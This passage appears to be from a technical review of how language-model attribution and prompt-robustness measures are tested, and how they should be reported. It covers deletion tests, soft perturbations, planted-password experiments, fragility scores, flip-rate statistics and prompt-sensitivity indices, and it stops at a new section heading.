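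One estimate is that 5% to 10% of tokens are decisive. Tokens plausibly differ greatly in importance, but neither of the measurements behind this estimate counts decisive tokens in generated text. One found that about 9% of tokens in natural text become noticeably easier to predict with distant context. Such tokens need not affect the final answer, and a token that does may depend only on the previous sentence. The other measured how much of a model's input attackers had to change, which was 5% to 10%.

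Giving key tokens a higher error rate than the rest also makes little difference by itself to the chance that the whole text is correct. Suppose that 9 of 100 tokens are key tokens with an error rate of 5%, and the rest have a rate of 0.1%. The text is correct 57.5% of the time, compared with 58.1% if every token had the same average rate. The growth in the number of key tokens with length matters much more. At 1,000 tokens, the probability falls to 0.4% if 9% of tokens are still key, but only to 23% if there are still nine key tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that the number grows more slowly than the text, which is hard to reconcile with a constant share of 9%. They acknowledge that nobody has measured the share and both error rates together on one task.

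Matteson compared the outcomes of choosing the top token and the runner-up, but only where the two were nearly tied. Repeating that comparison at every position in an answer would show what share of tokens can change the outcome. Weighting each position by how often a perturbation flips its token would show how much of the perturbation's damage those tokens cause.

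## Testing whether the measures are right

Gradients, attention weights and deletions can rank the tokens of the same prompt differently. Researchers compare the rankings with a faithfulness test, in which they ablate the highest-ranked tokens and measure how much the prediction worsens. Fragility scores need a different test, which checks whether small edits change the predictions more for prompts labeled fragile than for other prompts.

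### The deletion test

The standard faithfulness test works as follows:

1. Rank the prompt's tokens by attribution score.
2. Ablate the top few per cent and run the model on the result.
3. Record the change in the target token's log-probability.
4. Repeat with larger shares of the prompt.

The better the ranking, the more steeply the log-probability should fall. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) combines the falls into one number. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu and colleagues calculate it as

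AOPC = Σᵢ ½(kᵢ₊₁ − kᵢ)(Δᵢ + Δᵢ₊₁)

where Δᵢ is the change in log-probability after ablating a share kᵢ of the tokens. Suppose a prompt has 40 tokens, and the test ablates 5%, 10% and 20% of them.

| Order of ablation | 2 tokens (5%) | 4 tokens (10%) | 8 tokens (20%) | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By attribution score | −1.0 | −2.0 | −3.0 | −0.325 |
| Random | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.048 |

For the first row, the sum is ½ × 0.05 × (−3.0) + ½ × 0.10 × (−5.0) = −0.325. Dividing by the range of 0.15 gives the average change, about −2.2. Liu and colleagues describe their published scores as averages, but their formula doesn't include this division. Their scores are therefore more reliable for comparing methods than for judging the size of the effect.

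Papers differ on whether a higher or lower score is better. For Liu and colleagues, a more negative score is better. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) measures the area under the probability curve, so a lower score is better. Pramanik and colleagues describe the same kind of area but mark higher values as better, which would favour the worst ranking if taken literally. They also repeat the test deleting the least relevant tokens first, and measure the gap between the two curves.

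Two related scores compare probabilities after removing the top k tokens and after keeping only those tokens. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines them as

comprehensiveness = p(full prompt) − p(prompt without the top k tokens)

sufficiency = p(full prompt) − p(top k tokens alone)

A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, but both scores also depend on how the model uses its input. If either of two clues is enough to predict "Paris", then with k = 1, removing the top clue changes nothing and keeping only that clue preserves the prediction. Both scores are 0, so a correct ranking fails the comprehensiveness test. If the model needs both clues, both scores are 1, and the same ranking fails the sufficiency test. With k = 2, it passes both tests in both cases, so trying several values of k is useful.

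### Scores that ignore the correct token

Liu and colleagues ran the AOPC test on six models with 1,000 passages from each of two datasets, replacing the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors. LAMBADA contains story passages whose last word depends on distant context. IWSLT2017 contains German sentences from TED talks, and the target was the last word of the English translation. The table gives results for four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset.

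| Method | LLaMA-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5-3B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.26 | −0.23 | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | −1.10 | −0.67 | −1.39 | −1.20 |
| Gradient times input | −1.28 | −1.12 | −1.39 | −1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.30 | −1.16 | −1.34 | −1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.32 | −1.17 | −1.55 | −0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.32 | −1.17 | −1.41 | −1.20 |

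Fisher Scope, which scores each token's influence on the whole distribution, beat gradient times input in all twelve combinations, but only by 0.02 to 0.11. Temperature Scope was clearly the best method on story passages with the Qwen models, but it beat only random on translations with Gemma-3 4B. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemma's mix of local and global attention may affect how well gradients work.

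Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope never use the correct next token, yet they usually did as well as the methods that do. Liu and colleagues conclude that the tokens that most influence the whole distribution also strongly influence any particular prediction within it.

Fisher Scope's result may have a simpler explanation. The three target-specific methods all differentiated the target's logit, but the test measures its log-probability, which depends on how that logit compares with those of other tokens. When two tokens have nearly all the probability, Fisher Scope's direction is the difference between their output embeddings, as in a contrastive gradient. This brings it closer to what the test measures, even though the method isn't told which token is correct. A contrastive gradient would have been a fairer target-specific comparison, but the benchmark didn't include one.

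### Why a good score can mislead

A deletion test favours attribution methods that delete tokens in the same way. One example is Value Zeroing, which zeroes each token's representation in turn and measures the effect. Huang and Chan (2026) argue in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that it should in theory be the best possible method when the test measures changes in probability. As with leave-one-out, this is strictly true only when the test removes one token.

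Tests delete parts of the input in different ways. The *Attribution Graphs* study replaces sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, while *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) sets embeddings to zero. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing methods only under identical perturbations. A method can still do poorly when it uses the same kind of deletion as the test. Integrated gradients start from all-zero embeddings, but they did worst of the real methods on both Llama models in the *Jacobian Scopes* test, which inserts zero vectors.

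The ablated prompts are also unnatural. Liu and colleagues object to integrated gradients because models behave abnormally when embeddings are close to zero. The same objection applies to their own test, which puts zero vectors in up to a fifth of the positions. Random ablation provides a rough baseline for this effect.

The most basic problem is that nobody knows which tokens the model used. A deletion test can show that one ranking of the tokens predicts the effects of deletion better than another, but it can't show that either is correct.

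### Soft perturbations

Soft perturbation metrics test the scores themselves instead of only their order. The test keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and otherwise sets its embedding to zero. It then measures how far the output distribution has moved, using the Hellinger distance:

H(p, p′) = √(½ Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √p′ᵢ)²)

This is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no tokens in common. Let D_keep be the distance after this step, D_remove the distance after removing tokens with those same probabilities, and D₀ the distance after zeroing every token. The two metrics are

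soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D_keep) / D₀

soft comprehensiveness = D_remove / D₀

If zeroing everything moves the output by 0.8 and keeping the high-scoring tokens moves it by only 0.2, soft sufficiency is 0.75.

Huang and Chan found that a method can look better on these metrics without identifying the important tokens, because a method that gives higher scores on average keeps more tokens. On film reviews given to Llama-3.1-8B, random scoring kept 80 tokens on average and had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, higher than the 0.086 to 0.089 of four gradient-based methods that kept 18 to 21 tokens.

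Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same share π of the tokens on average. Suppose one method scores three tokens 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. The first keeps 1.5 tokens on average and the second 1.07, although both rank the tokens identically. Squaring the first method's scores gives the second method's scores, which removes the difference. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and combine the results.

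After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. No method was clearly best. On comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three of the seven existing methods on one model and two on the other. These results count against the attribution methods, the test or both.

Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models. On one model, its lead depends on a single dataset, BoolQ, where scores are several times higher than on the other four. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM ranks fourth on that model. Huang and Chan also chose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses for each model and dataset using these same metrics, which gives it an advantage.

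Soft perturbations don't solve the problem of unnatural inputs, as Huang and Chan acknowledge, because every sample still contains zeroed embeddings.

### When measures disagree

The best method can depend on the dataset, even with the same model and test. Huang and Chan also ran an ordinary deletion test, removing 5% of the tokens at a time and counting how many predictions flipped. The table gives the area under the flip curve for Llama-3.1-8B, which is roughly the average share that flipped. Higher is better.

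| Method | Film reviews (IMDb) | Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.177 | 0.229 |
| Gradient norm | 0.168 | 0.296 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.257 | 0.239 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.262 | 0.249 |

The gradient norm did slightly worse than random on film reviews, where Value Zeroing did best, but it did best of the four on the yes-or-no questions. A benchmark on one task is therefore weak evidence for choosing a method for another. *RIFT* (2026) notes that few studies have compared attention-based scores with causal effects in next-token models, and that those studies found moderate to weak agreement for attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers.

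The same measure can also give different results in different models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines whether an open model can be used to explain a closed one. It removes parts of BoolQ prompts and compares the effects across models. The median agreement was 0.451 when it removed whole sentences and 0.168 when it removed single words. For every pair of models, the effects of the removals agreed less than the predictions did.

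This seems to conflict with the high correlation that Maiorca and colleagues found between different models' influence scores, but those scores measure only the size of a deletion's effect, not its direction. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, the size of the change in internal states agreed well across models (r² = 0.86), but how far the change pointed towards one answer or the other did not (r² = 0.20). A small open model may therefore help find the words that matter in a larger model without showing which answer those words favour.

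Two measures can disagree without either being wrong. Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values, for example, should differ when one clue in the input can replace another. A disagreement is more worrying when both scores are meant to predict the effect of the same deletion.

### Planting the answer in the prompt

One way to obtain a known answer is to create the dependency. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long, unrelated text and asked for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they calculated

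hit ratio = score of the system prompt, hidden sentence and question / total score

The system prompt begins with general instructions. Everything else is a distractor and should score close to zero. The table gives the hit ratios for Llama-2-7B.

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Gradient norm | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient times input | 12.2% | 1.7% |
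| TokenSHAP (Shapley values) | 17.7% | 5.2% |
| AT2 (learned attention weights) | 21.2% | 6.6% |
| ABO | 41.8% | 18.8% |

The existing methods gave most of their total score to distractors, often common words such as "the" and "of" or punctuation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the methods score tokens that attract attention as if they influenced the answer, and that the methods become much less accurate in long prompts.

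The first conclusion is better supported than the second. Suppose each of 75 relevant tokens scores 10 and each distractor scores 1. The ranking is perfect, but the hit ratio falls from 45% with 925 distractors to 16% with 3,925. Dividing each hit ratio by the value it would have if all tokens scored equally helps correct for this. For AT2, the corrected ratio is 2.8 at 1,000 tokens and 3.5 at 4,000, so AT2 distinguished relevant tokens from distractors at least as well in the longer prompts. The gradient norm did get worse, with its corrected ratio falling from 1.5 to 1.2.

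The measures also look better in a pruning test, which depends only on how they rank the tokens. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts. With half the tokens gone, Qwen3-14B still answered 79.6% of questions correctly when tokens were ranked by the gradient norm and 81.7% when they were ranked by ABO, compared with 45.5% for the baseline that scores every token equally. The methods differed clearly only at extreme levels of pruning. With 95% of the tokens gone, accuracy was 10.1% for the gradient norm, 36.2% for AT2 and 51.2% for ABO.

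The hidden-sentence test also has weaknesses. The hit ratio counts the whole system prompt as relevant, so a method that gave all its credit to the first token would score 100%. Distractors may also have small but real effects on the probabilities, which a sensitivity measure should detect. And because the task is simple retrieval, good results on it may not hold for prompts that require reasoning.

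### Attention Bias Optimization

Zhang and colleagues developed ABO (Attention Bias Optimization) as an alternative to the existing methods. The idea came from a version of the test with three contradictory passwords, in which the model tended to choose the first, "Yin". When the researchers increased the attention scores of the sentence containing the second password, "Vin", the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40% and the model's answer changed to "Vin".

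ABO gives each input token i a bias αᵢ and adds it to every attention score for that token, in all heads and layers. This multiplies the token's attention weight by e^αᵢ before the softmax divides by the total. If a head divides its attention equally between two tokens, a bias of 1 on one of them raises its share from 50% to 73%.

An optimiser then finds the biases that minimise

−log p(target | prompt, α) + λ Σᵢ σ(αᵢ)

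where σ is the sigmoid function and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term favours biases that make the target more likely. The second penalises high biases, so tokens that don't help should end up with low ones. The learned biases are the attribution scores. Nothing disappears from the prompt, which avoids the gap that a deletion leaves.

ABO was the best method in every hidden-sentence comparison, but at 10,000 tokens it still assigned about 85% of its total score to distractors. It needs a separate optimisation for each prompt, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results can vary between runs.

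Its scores also measure something slightly different from other attribution scores. A high bias shows that more attention to a token would make the target more likely, not that the token contributed to the original prediction. Both are true when the model has to copy a password, but a word that received almost no attention could also get a high score.

### Correcting an error

If an attribution method correctly identifies the token responsible for a model's mistake, changing how the model uses that token should correct the mistake. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a maths problem describes a dance class of 20 students. Twenty per cent take contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz and the rest take hip-hop. The model overlooked "remaining" and calculated 25% of all 20 students, so it answered 55% for hip-hop. Increasing its attention to "remaining" led to the correct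 answer, 60%.

They repeated this with 50 GSM8K problems that the model had misread, and 45 of the answers became correct. This shows that increasing attention to particular words can correct such mistakes, but the researchers chose the words by hand, so it doesn't test whether ABO can find them. They also report no control that increased attention to other words, so some answers might have changed after any disturbance.

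*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) starts from the attribution scores instead. It compares the wrong token with the right one and looks for an explanation in a heat map of the input. On three benchmarks, including IFEval and EvalPlus, the heat map alone showed a recognisable sign of the problem in most failures, though errors in numerical reasoning often required closer analysis of the model's internal states. Such a sign suggests a plausible cause but doesn't test it. A stronger test would change the highlighted token, and a randomly chosen one for comparison, and count how often each change corrects the answer.

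### Do fragile prompts change more?

Faithfulness tests evaluate rankings of tokens within a prompt, but a robustness score ranks whole prompts. The natural way to test it is to apply similar edits to the highest- and lowest-scoring prompts and compare how much the model's predictions change. *SALMAN* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to test a score that is computed without editing any prompts.

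Their score compares distances between prompts at the model's first and last layers. They represent each prompt by one vector per layer and link similar prompts in a graph. The distance between two prompts is the electrical resistance between them if each link were a resistor. For two neighbouring prompts, let γ be the distance at the last layer divided by the distance at the first. A prompt's score is the average over its neighbours of

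γ³ + 1/γ³

The average is 2 if the model preserves every distance, and 8.125 if it doubles them all or halves them all. So a high score for a prompt means that the model moves similar inputs farther apart or different inputs closer together.

Cheng and colleagues took the 1% of prompts with the lowest scores and the 1% with the highest. They used spaCy, a language-processing library, to edit both groups by the same amount, then measured the cosine similarity between the model's output vectors before and after the edits. The table compares three ways of ranking prompts for GPT-2, on film-review sentences (SST-2) and on sentence pairs that may or may not support each other (MNLI).

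| Ranking | SST-2, "robust" | SST-2, "fragile" | MNLI, "robust" | MNLI, "fragile" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the embeddings | 0.9953 | 0.9986 | 0.9918 | 0.9898 |
| Jacobian | 0.9964 | 0.9965 | 0.9942 | 0.9793 |
| SALMAN | 0.9981 | 0.9772 | 0.9995 | 0.9730 |

The Jacobian-based ranking barely separated the two groups on SST-2, with a difference of 0.0001 in the wrong direction. It worked much better on MNLI, where its gap was 0.0149 and SALMAN's was 0.0265. The ranking by embedding size was clearly backwards on SST-2, which is easy to miss because the paper gives all the gaps as positive numbers. SALMAN's gap on SST-2 corresponds to rotations of about 4° for robust prompts and 12° for fragile ones. SALMAN's scores also separated the two groups in Llama-2-7B and in several smaller models, including BERT.

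This is evidence that SALMAN finds prompts whose internal representations move more, but not that their predictions flip more often. The score depends on distances between last-layer vectors, so the test measures something close to what went into the score. A second measure, KL divergence, partly addresses this concern. For GPT-2 on SST-2, the edits caused a divergence of 0.19 in the fragile group and less than 0.000001 in the robust group, but a large divergence can still leave the top token unchanged.

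Comparing only the top and bottom 1% also leaves out the other 98% of prompts, where a useful score should still predict which are more fragile. The poor result for the Jacobian on SST-2 doesn't rule out the first-order adversarial margin, because that margin also uses the top token's lead. A more direct test would sort all prompts by each score, apply the same edits, and count the flips in each tenth. The logit margin alone would be a good baseline, since it takes only one run per prompt.

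## Combining the measures into a report

A report on robustness has to give several measures, along with the settings that produced each one. A prediction can keep its top token whichever word we delete and still change when the server puts the prompt in a different batch, and no single measure covers both cases. A report on a whole dataset also has to summarise hundreds of decisions without letting a few extreme values dominate.

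### A report on one decision

The table shows a possible report on the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". The logits and deletions come from the earlier examples, but the embedding search and rerun results are invented.

| Field | Entry | Settings to give with it |
|---|---|---|
| Top token and runner-up | "Paris" (67.7%), "France" (30.4%) | Model version, exact prompt, number format |
| Logit margin | 0.8 | Same as above |
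| Most influential deletions | "Eiffel" −1.2, "Tower" −0.3, "is" +0.2 (change in margin) | What fills the gap |
| Smallest flipping set | 1 deletion ("Eiffel") | Which tokens the search could delete, and whether it tried every smaller set |
| Embedding margin | At most 0.71 | Norm (Euclidean), tokens that could move ("Eiffel"), search budget (20 rivals, 10 restarts) |
| Repeatability | Same top token in 100 of 100 reruns, margin 0.77 to 0.83 | Hardware, batch sizes |

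Naming the second most likely token helps a reader judge whether a change in the top prediction would matter. For example, "France" would keep the sentence true, but "Rome" would make it false.

The deletion scores should be changes in the margin, not shares of a total. If deleting three words lowers the margin by 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1, their shares are 75%, 19% and 6%. Drops of 0.012, 0.003 and 0.001 would give the same shares, even though they would barely change the prediction.

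The report needs a second entry for the smallest flipping set, limited to words that shouldn't affect the answer. Here, deleting "The" or "is" alone doesn't flip the prediction, which is better evidence about fragility than the flip from deleting "Eiffel".

The embedding margin is an upper limit, so a failed search should be reported as "no flip found up to length 2 in 10 restarts" rather than "margin above 2". The search budget matters most when comparing models. A model tested with 100 restarts can look more fragile than one tested with 10 only because the longer search had more chances to find a nearby flip.

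How to measure repeatability depends on the output. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) runs each data-science prompt about 100 times under the same conditions and records how often the model completes the task, gets it right and writes code that runs. Repeated sampling makes sense for long answers like these. For a single next token, the softmax gives the exact probability of every outcome, so there is no need to estimate it by sampling. Greedy reruns in different batches are more useful, because they show whether numerical noise can change the top token.

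Detecting rarer failures takes more repeats. If a prompt fails 5% of the time, all three runs in a set of three will succeed in 86% of cases. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimated failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. That many samples is enough for common failures, but 50 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%, at 95% confidence.

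### Why the measures should stay separate

If we add the fields into one robustness score, which prompt scores higher can depend on the choice of units, because a logit margin and an embedding distance have different units. Suppose prompt A has a margin of 2.0 logits and an embedding distance of 0.5, and prompt B has 1.0 and 1.2. The totals are 2.5 and 2.2, so A looks more robust. If every embedding has length 0.5 and we express the distances as multiples of that length, they double, the totals become 3.0 and 3.4, and B looks more robust, even though the model and the prompts are the same.

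Dividing each measure by its standard deviation removes the units, but a prompt's score then depends on which other prompts are in the dataset. In a total, a high value on one measure can also hide a worryingly low value on another.

Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, put their measures on a common scale but report them separately. They gave 11 models 16 prompts from each of six datasets and varied the prompts' politeness, spacing, punctuation, capitals, length and sentence form. For each kind of behaviour, a prompt's instability is

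s = √( (1/n) Σᵥ (Δᵥ / R)² )

where Δᵥ is the change caused by variation v, n is the number of variations and R is a fixed divisor for that behaviour. Squaring prevents opposite changes from cancelling. If four variations cause scaled changes of 0.1, −0.1, 0.3 and 0, their plain average is 0.075, but s is 0.17.

The table gives the average instability of the three commercial models. BLEU measures overlap in wording and BERTScore measures similarity in meaning. Mirroring is the tendency to copy surface features of the prompt, such as its length or odd punctuation.

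| Model | Wording (BLEU) | Meaning (BERTScore) | Mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.414 | 0.056 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.312 | 0.105 | 0.005 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.505 | 0.120 | 0.061 |

GPT-5.4's answers changed more in wording than Gemini's, but only about half as much in meaning. Adding the three scores would rank Gemini as more stable (0.42 against 0.49), mainly because BLEU produces the largest numbers. Someone who needs the meaning to stay the same would rank GPT-5.4 first.

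The common scale doesn't make the scores fully comparable, because the divisors are partly arbitrary. Omar and colleagues treat instability below 0.05 as negligible. They find that the instability of entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, is at most 0.012 in any model. But they divide changes in entropy by 10, so the limit corresponds to a change of 0.5 per token. With a divisor of 2, the highest value would be 0.06, which is above the limit.

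Omar and colleagues also conclude that the measures capture independent kinds of failure. Their main example is Qwen3.5-9B, which had the most stable text of the eight open models but the least stable log-probabilities. One example like this shows that the two measures aren't perfectly correlated, but they could still be moderately correlated. The log-probabilities are also summed over the whole answer, so they can shift just because its length changes.

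Their finding that models can change rank from one dataset to another is plausible, but 16 prompts per dataset are too few to confirm each reversal. Gemini's wording was more stable than GPT-5.4's overall. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, it was slightly less stable, by 0.019 with a standard error of about 0.09.

### A report on a dataset

The flip rate at several perturbation sizes is the most informative summary of a dataset. Suppose a search on ten prompts finds embedding margins of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.5 for nine of them, and no flip up to size 2 for the tenth.

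| Perturbation length | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a known flip | 20% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

The true percentages may be higher, since the search can miss flips. The median margin is 0.55, and the most fragile tenth of prompts has a margin of 0.05. A report needs both values, because a system with a high median can still fail often on its most fragile prompts. Estimating low quantiles requires many prompts, since the lowest 5% contains ten prompts in a set of 200 but only one in a set of 20.

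The prompt without a flip should stay in the dataset, because leaving it out would bias the results towards fragility. Entering its margin as 2 would be a guess. The median can still be reported, since it is 0.55 whether the tenth margin is 2.1 or 200, but the mean would need an exact value.

A mean can mislead badly when one value is far larger than the rest, as can happen with the Token Constraint Bound. This bound is a first-order estimate of how far the final hidden state can move before the probabilities change by a set amount. The eight values that Liu and colleagues give for the GSM8K problem about trimming trees range from 8.20 to 49,450.23. Their mean is about 6,219, roughly 60 times the second-highest value, while their median is 52.6. The logit margins for the same eight prompts have a mean of 5.29 and a median of 5.28, so it hardly matters which of the two is reported for them.

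In the same paper's illustrative table, the mean bound for the original prompts is higher for ambiguous MMLU questions (1,983) than for questions the model answers reliably (771.5), even though the ambiguous questions have a smaller average logit margin (1.5 versus 4.5). A few huge values could produce this pattern. Medians would show whether the typical ambiguous question had a higher bound.

Repetitive text can also inflate an average. Liu and colleagues observe that the bound can stay high while a model is stuck in a loop. A dataset that includes every position in such a text would contain many very stable predictions that don't indicate a good answer.

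**The uncertainty of a flip rate** depends on how many decisions went into it. If 30 of 200 decisions flip, the rate is 15%. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, is

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

With p = 0.15, n = 200 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs from 10.7% to 20.6%.

This calculation assumes that the decisions are independent, which is unlikely if several come from the same prompt. Suppose the 200 decisions come from 20 prompts, ten from each, and flips within a prompt have a correlation of 0.3. The effective number of decisions is then

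200 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3) = 200 / 3.7 ≈ 54

and the interval widens to between about 8% and 27%. Adding more positions from the same prompts hardly helps. Even with an unlimited number of positions, 20 prompts would be worth only 20 / 0.3 ≈ 67 independent decisions. Testing one position in each of 200 prompts would give the full 200.

If the correlation is unknown, one can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts. Each resample draws 20 prompts at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and the flip rate is computed on that draw. After several thousand resamples, the middle 95% of the flip rates is an approximate 95% confidence interval.

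*SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a method for evaluating language models that write software, recommends choosing the number of runs based on the precision required rather than using a fixed number such as 100. For a flip rate near 15%, an interval of about ±5 percentage points requires 196 independent decisions, and ±2 points requires about 1,225. It also recommends reporting average quality, consistency between runs, and the uncertainty of both in every evaluation.

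**A worst-case measure needs a fixed number of edits.** If each edit has an independent 5% chance of flipping the prediction, the chance that at least one edit flips it is 40% with ten edits and 92% with fifty. A model tested with fifty edits will therefore look much worse than an equally robust one tested with ten.

Studies that use different numbers of edits per prompt can be compared if they publish the result of every edit. Suppose two of a prompt's fifty edits caused flips. The chance that a random selection of ten edits includes at least one of those two is 1 − (40 × 39)/(50 × 49), or 36%. Averaging this chance over prompts gives the expected worst-case flip rate for ten edits.

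**Splitting results by confidence** helps explain why flip rates differ. Suppose two models each flip on 40% of low-margin prompts and 5% of high-margin prompts. If 20% of the first model's prompts have low margins, its overall flip rate is 12%. If 60% of the second model's prompts do, its rate is 26%. The second model flips more often because more of its prompts have low margins, but it is no more sensitive than the first at a given margin.

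A report should also **separate results by edit type**, because an average over typos, synonyms and rearranged sentences depends on how many of each the experimenter included. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tests 23 models and reports results for synonym replacements separately from those for changes in grammar, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one.

### Drop rates and spreads

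Much of the earlier work on prompt robustness used a single summary number. The performance drop rate, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *PromptRobust*, is the relative loss of performance after an edit:

performance drop rate = 1 − (performance with the edited prompt / performance with the original)

A fall from 80% to 60% gives a drop rate of 25%, and a fall from 40% to 20% gives 50%, although both models lost 20 percentage points. The rate can be negative if the edit improves the prompt.

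*A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) describes this measure alongside the attack success rate, usually defined as the share of originally correct answers that an edit makes wrong. The two can differ widely on the same data. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and an edit makes 10 of those answers wrong and corrects 8 of the other 20.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
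|---|---|---|
| Performance drop rate | 1 − 78/80 | 2.5% |
| Attack success rate | 10/80 | 12.5% |
| Answers that changed between right and wrong | 18/100 | 18% |

Only the last row includes corrections as well as new errors, so it is the closest of the three to a flip rate. It still leaves out cases where one wrong answer replaces another.

Zhu and colleagues wrote 4,788 edited prompts for 13 datasets, mostly by searching for edits that lowered a model's score. Word replacements lowered scores the most, with average drop rates of 31% and 33% for two attack methods. The average drop rates were 21% and 17% for character edits, and 12% and 11% for irrelevant text added at the end. The paper's introduction gives 39% for word replacements, which doesn't match either figure in its results.

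The averages don't show how much the results vary between prompts. For one word-replacement method, the mean drop was 0.31 and the standard deviation was 0.33, so some prompts lost almost all their performance while others lost little or none. A median and a lower quantile of performance would describe such results better.

GPT-4's average drop of 8%, compared with 18% for ChatGPT, is also hard to interpret. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on prompts they had designed to mislead ChatGPT, because searching for edits on GPT-4 would have been too expensive. Edits designed for GPT-4 might have caused a larger drop.

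Another early summary is the spread between prompt formats. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of a prompt, such as the separator after "Passage", the capitals in a label, or the choice between "(A)" and "[A]". They defined

spread = accuracy with the best format − accuracy with the worst format

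Across 53 tasks with ten formats each, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest spread was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. *Beyond Confidence* cites this figure as 76%.

To test many formats cheaply, Sclar and colleagues use half their budget to search for the best format and half to search for the worst, spending most of it on likely candidates. With GPT-3.5, they covered 320 formats per task for less than $10 on average and found a median spread of 6.4 points.

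The prompt format can change which model scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format about 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant.

The spread grows with the number of formats tested, just as the worst case grows with the number of edits. If accuracies across formats follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected spread is about 9 points for ten formats and 15 for a hundred. Sclar and colleagues therefore call their ten-format results lower bounds on the true spread. However, testing each format on a limited number of questions inflates the measured spread, because noise in the estimates tends to widen the gap between the highest and lowest.

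### Prompt-sensitivity indices

Drop rates and spreads change only when answers become right or wrong. *POSIX* (Chatterjee and Bhatia, 2024) proposed an index based on the relative change in a response's log-likelihood when another prompt with the same intent replaces the original. The index can detect a shift in probability before the response's text changes. In the paper's tests, changing the prompt's template had the largest effect on multiple-choice tasks, while paraphrasing had the largest effect on open-ended ones.

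Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compare how groups of words work together under two versions of a prompt. For a group S, the interaction is

I(S) = Σ over S′ ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) · v(S′)

where v(S′) is the model's score for the right answer when, of the words it analyses, it can see only those in S′. For the two landmarks that point to "Paris", this is the score with both, minus the score with each one alone, plus the score with neither. On the simple 0-to-1 scale of the earlier example, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 if either clue is enough and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 if the model needs both. Interactions therefore distinguish two cases that get the same Shapley values.

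Their sensitivity index is the average, over all important interactions, of

|I − I′| / ( (|I| + |I′|) / 2 )

where I and I′ are the interaction's values under the two versions. In one of their examples, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.6242 to 0.6076, which gives 0.03. Another, between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs", went from 0.5175 to −0.0594, which gives 2. Any change of sign gives exactly 2, however small the numbers, so a shift from 0.11 to −0.01 counts as much as one from 0.9 to −0.9.

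In Qin and colleagues' examples, 60% to 80% of the important interactions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same. They regard this as instability that the output doesn't reveal. Some of it may come from the method. Most of the scores in the formula come from prompts with missing words, and the model's behaviour on these may be a poor guide to its behaviour on the full prompt. The formula also adds up errors. An interaction between four words combines 16 scores, so independent errors in the scores produce an error four times as large in the result. This could partly explain why interactions between many words were the least stable.

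Across these studies, worked examples in the prompt usually make models less sensitive to small changes. Zhu and colleagues found average performance drops of 21% with examples and 33% to 34% without. Chatterjee and Bhatia report that even one example almost always reduces sensitivity, and Qin and colleagues found the same tendency in tests of 50 open models. Sclar and colleagues still found large spreads in performance with examples, so adding them doesn't fully remove the sensitivity.

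Qin and colleagues found that increasing model size and fine-tuning on instructions both reduce sensitivity, while Chatterjee and Bhatia found that neither does so reliably. Both findings could be correct, because one index measures interactions between words and the other measures the likelihood of responses.

### Real sensitivity or a scoring artefact

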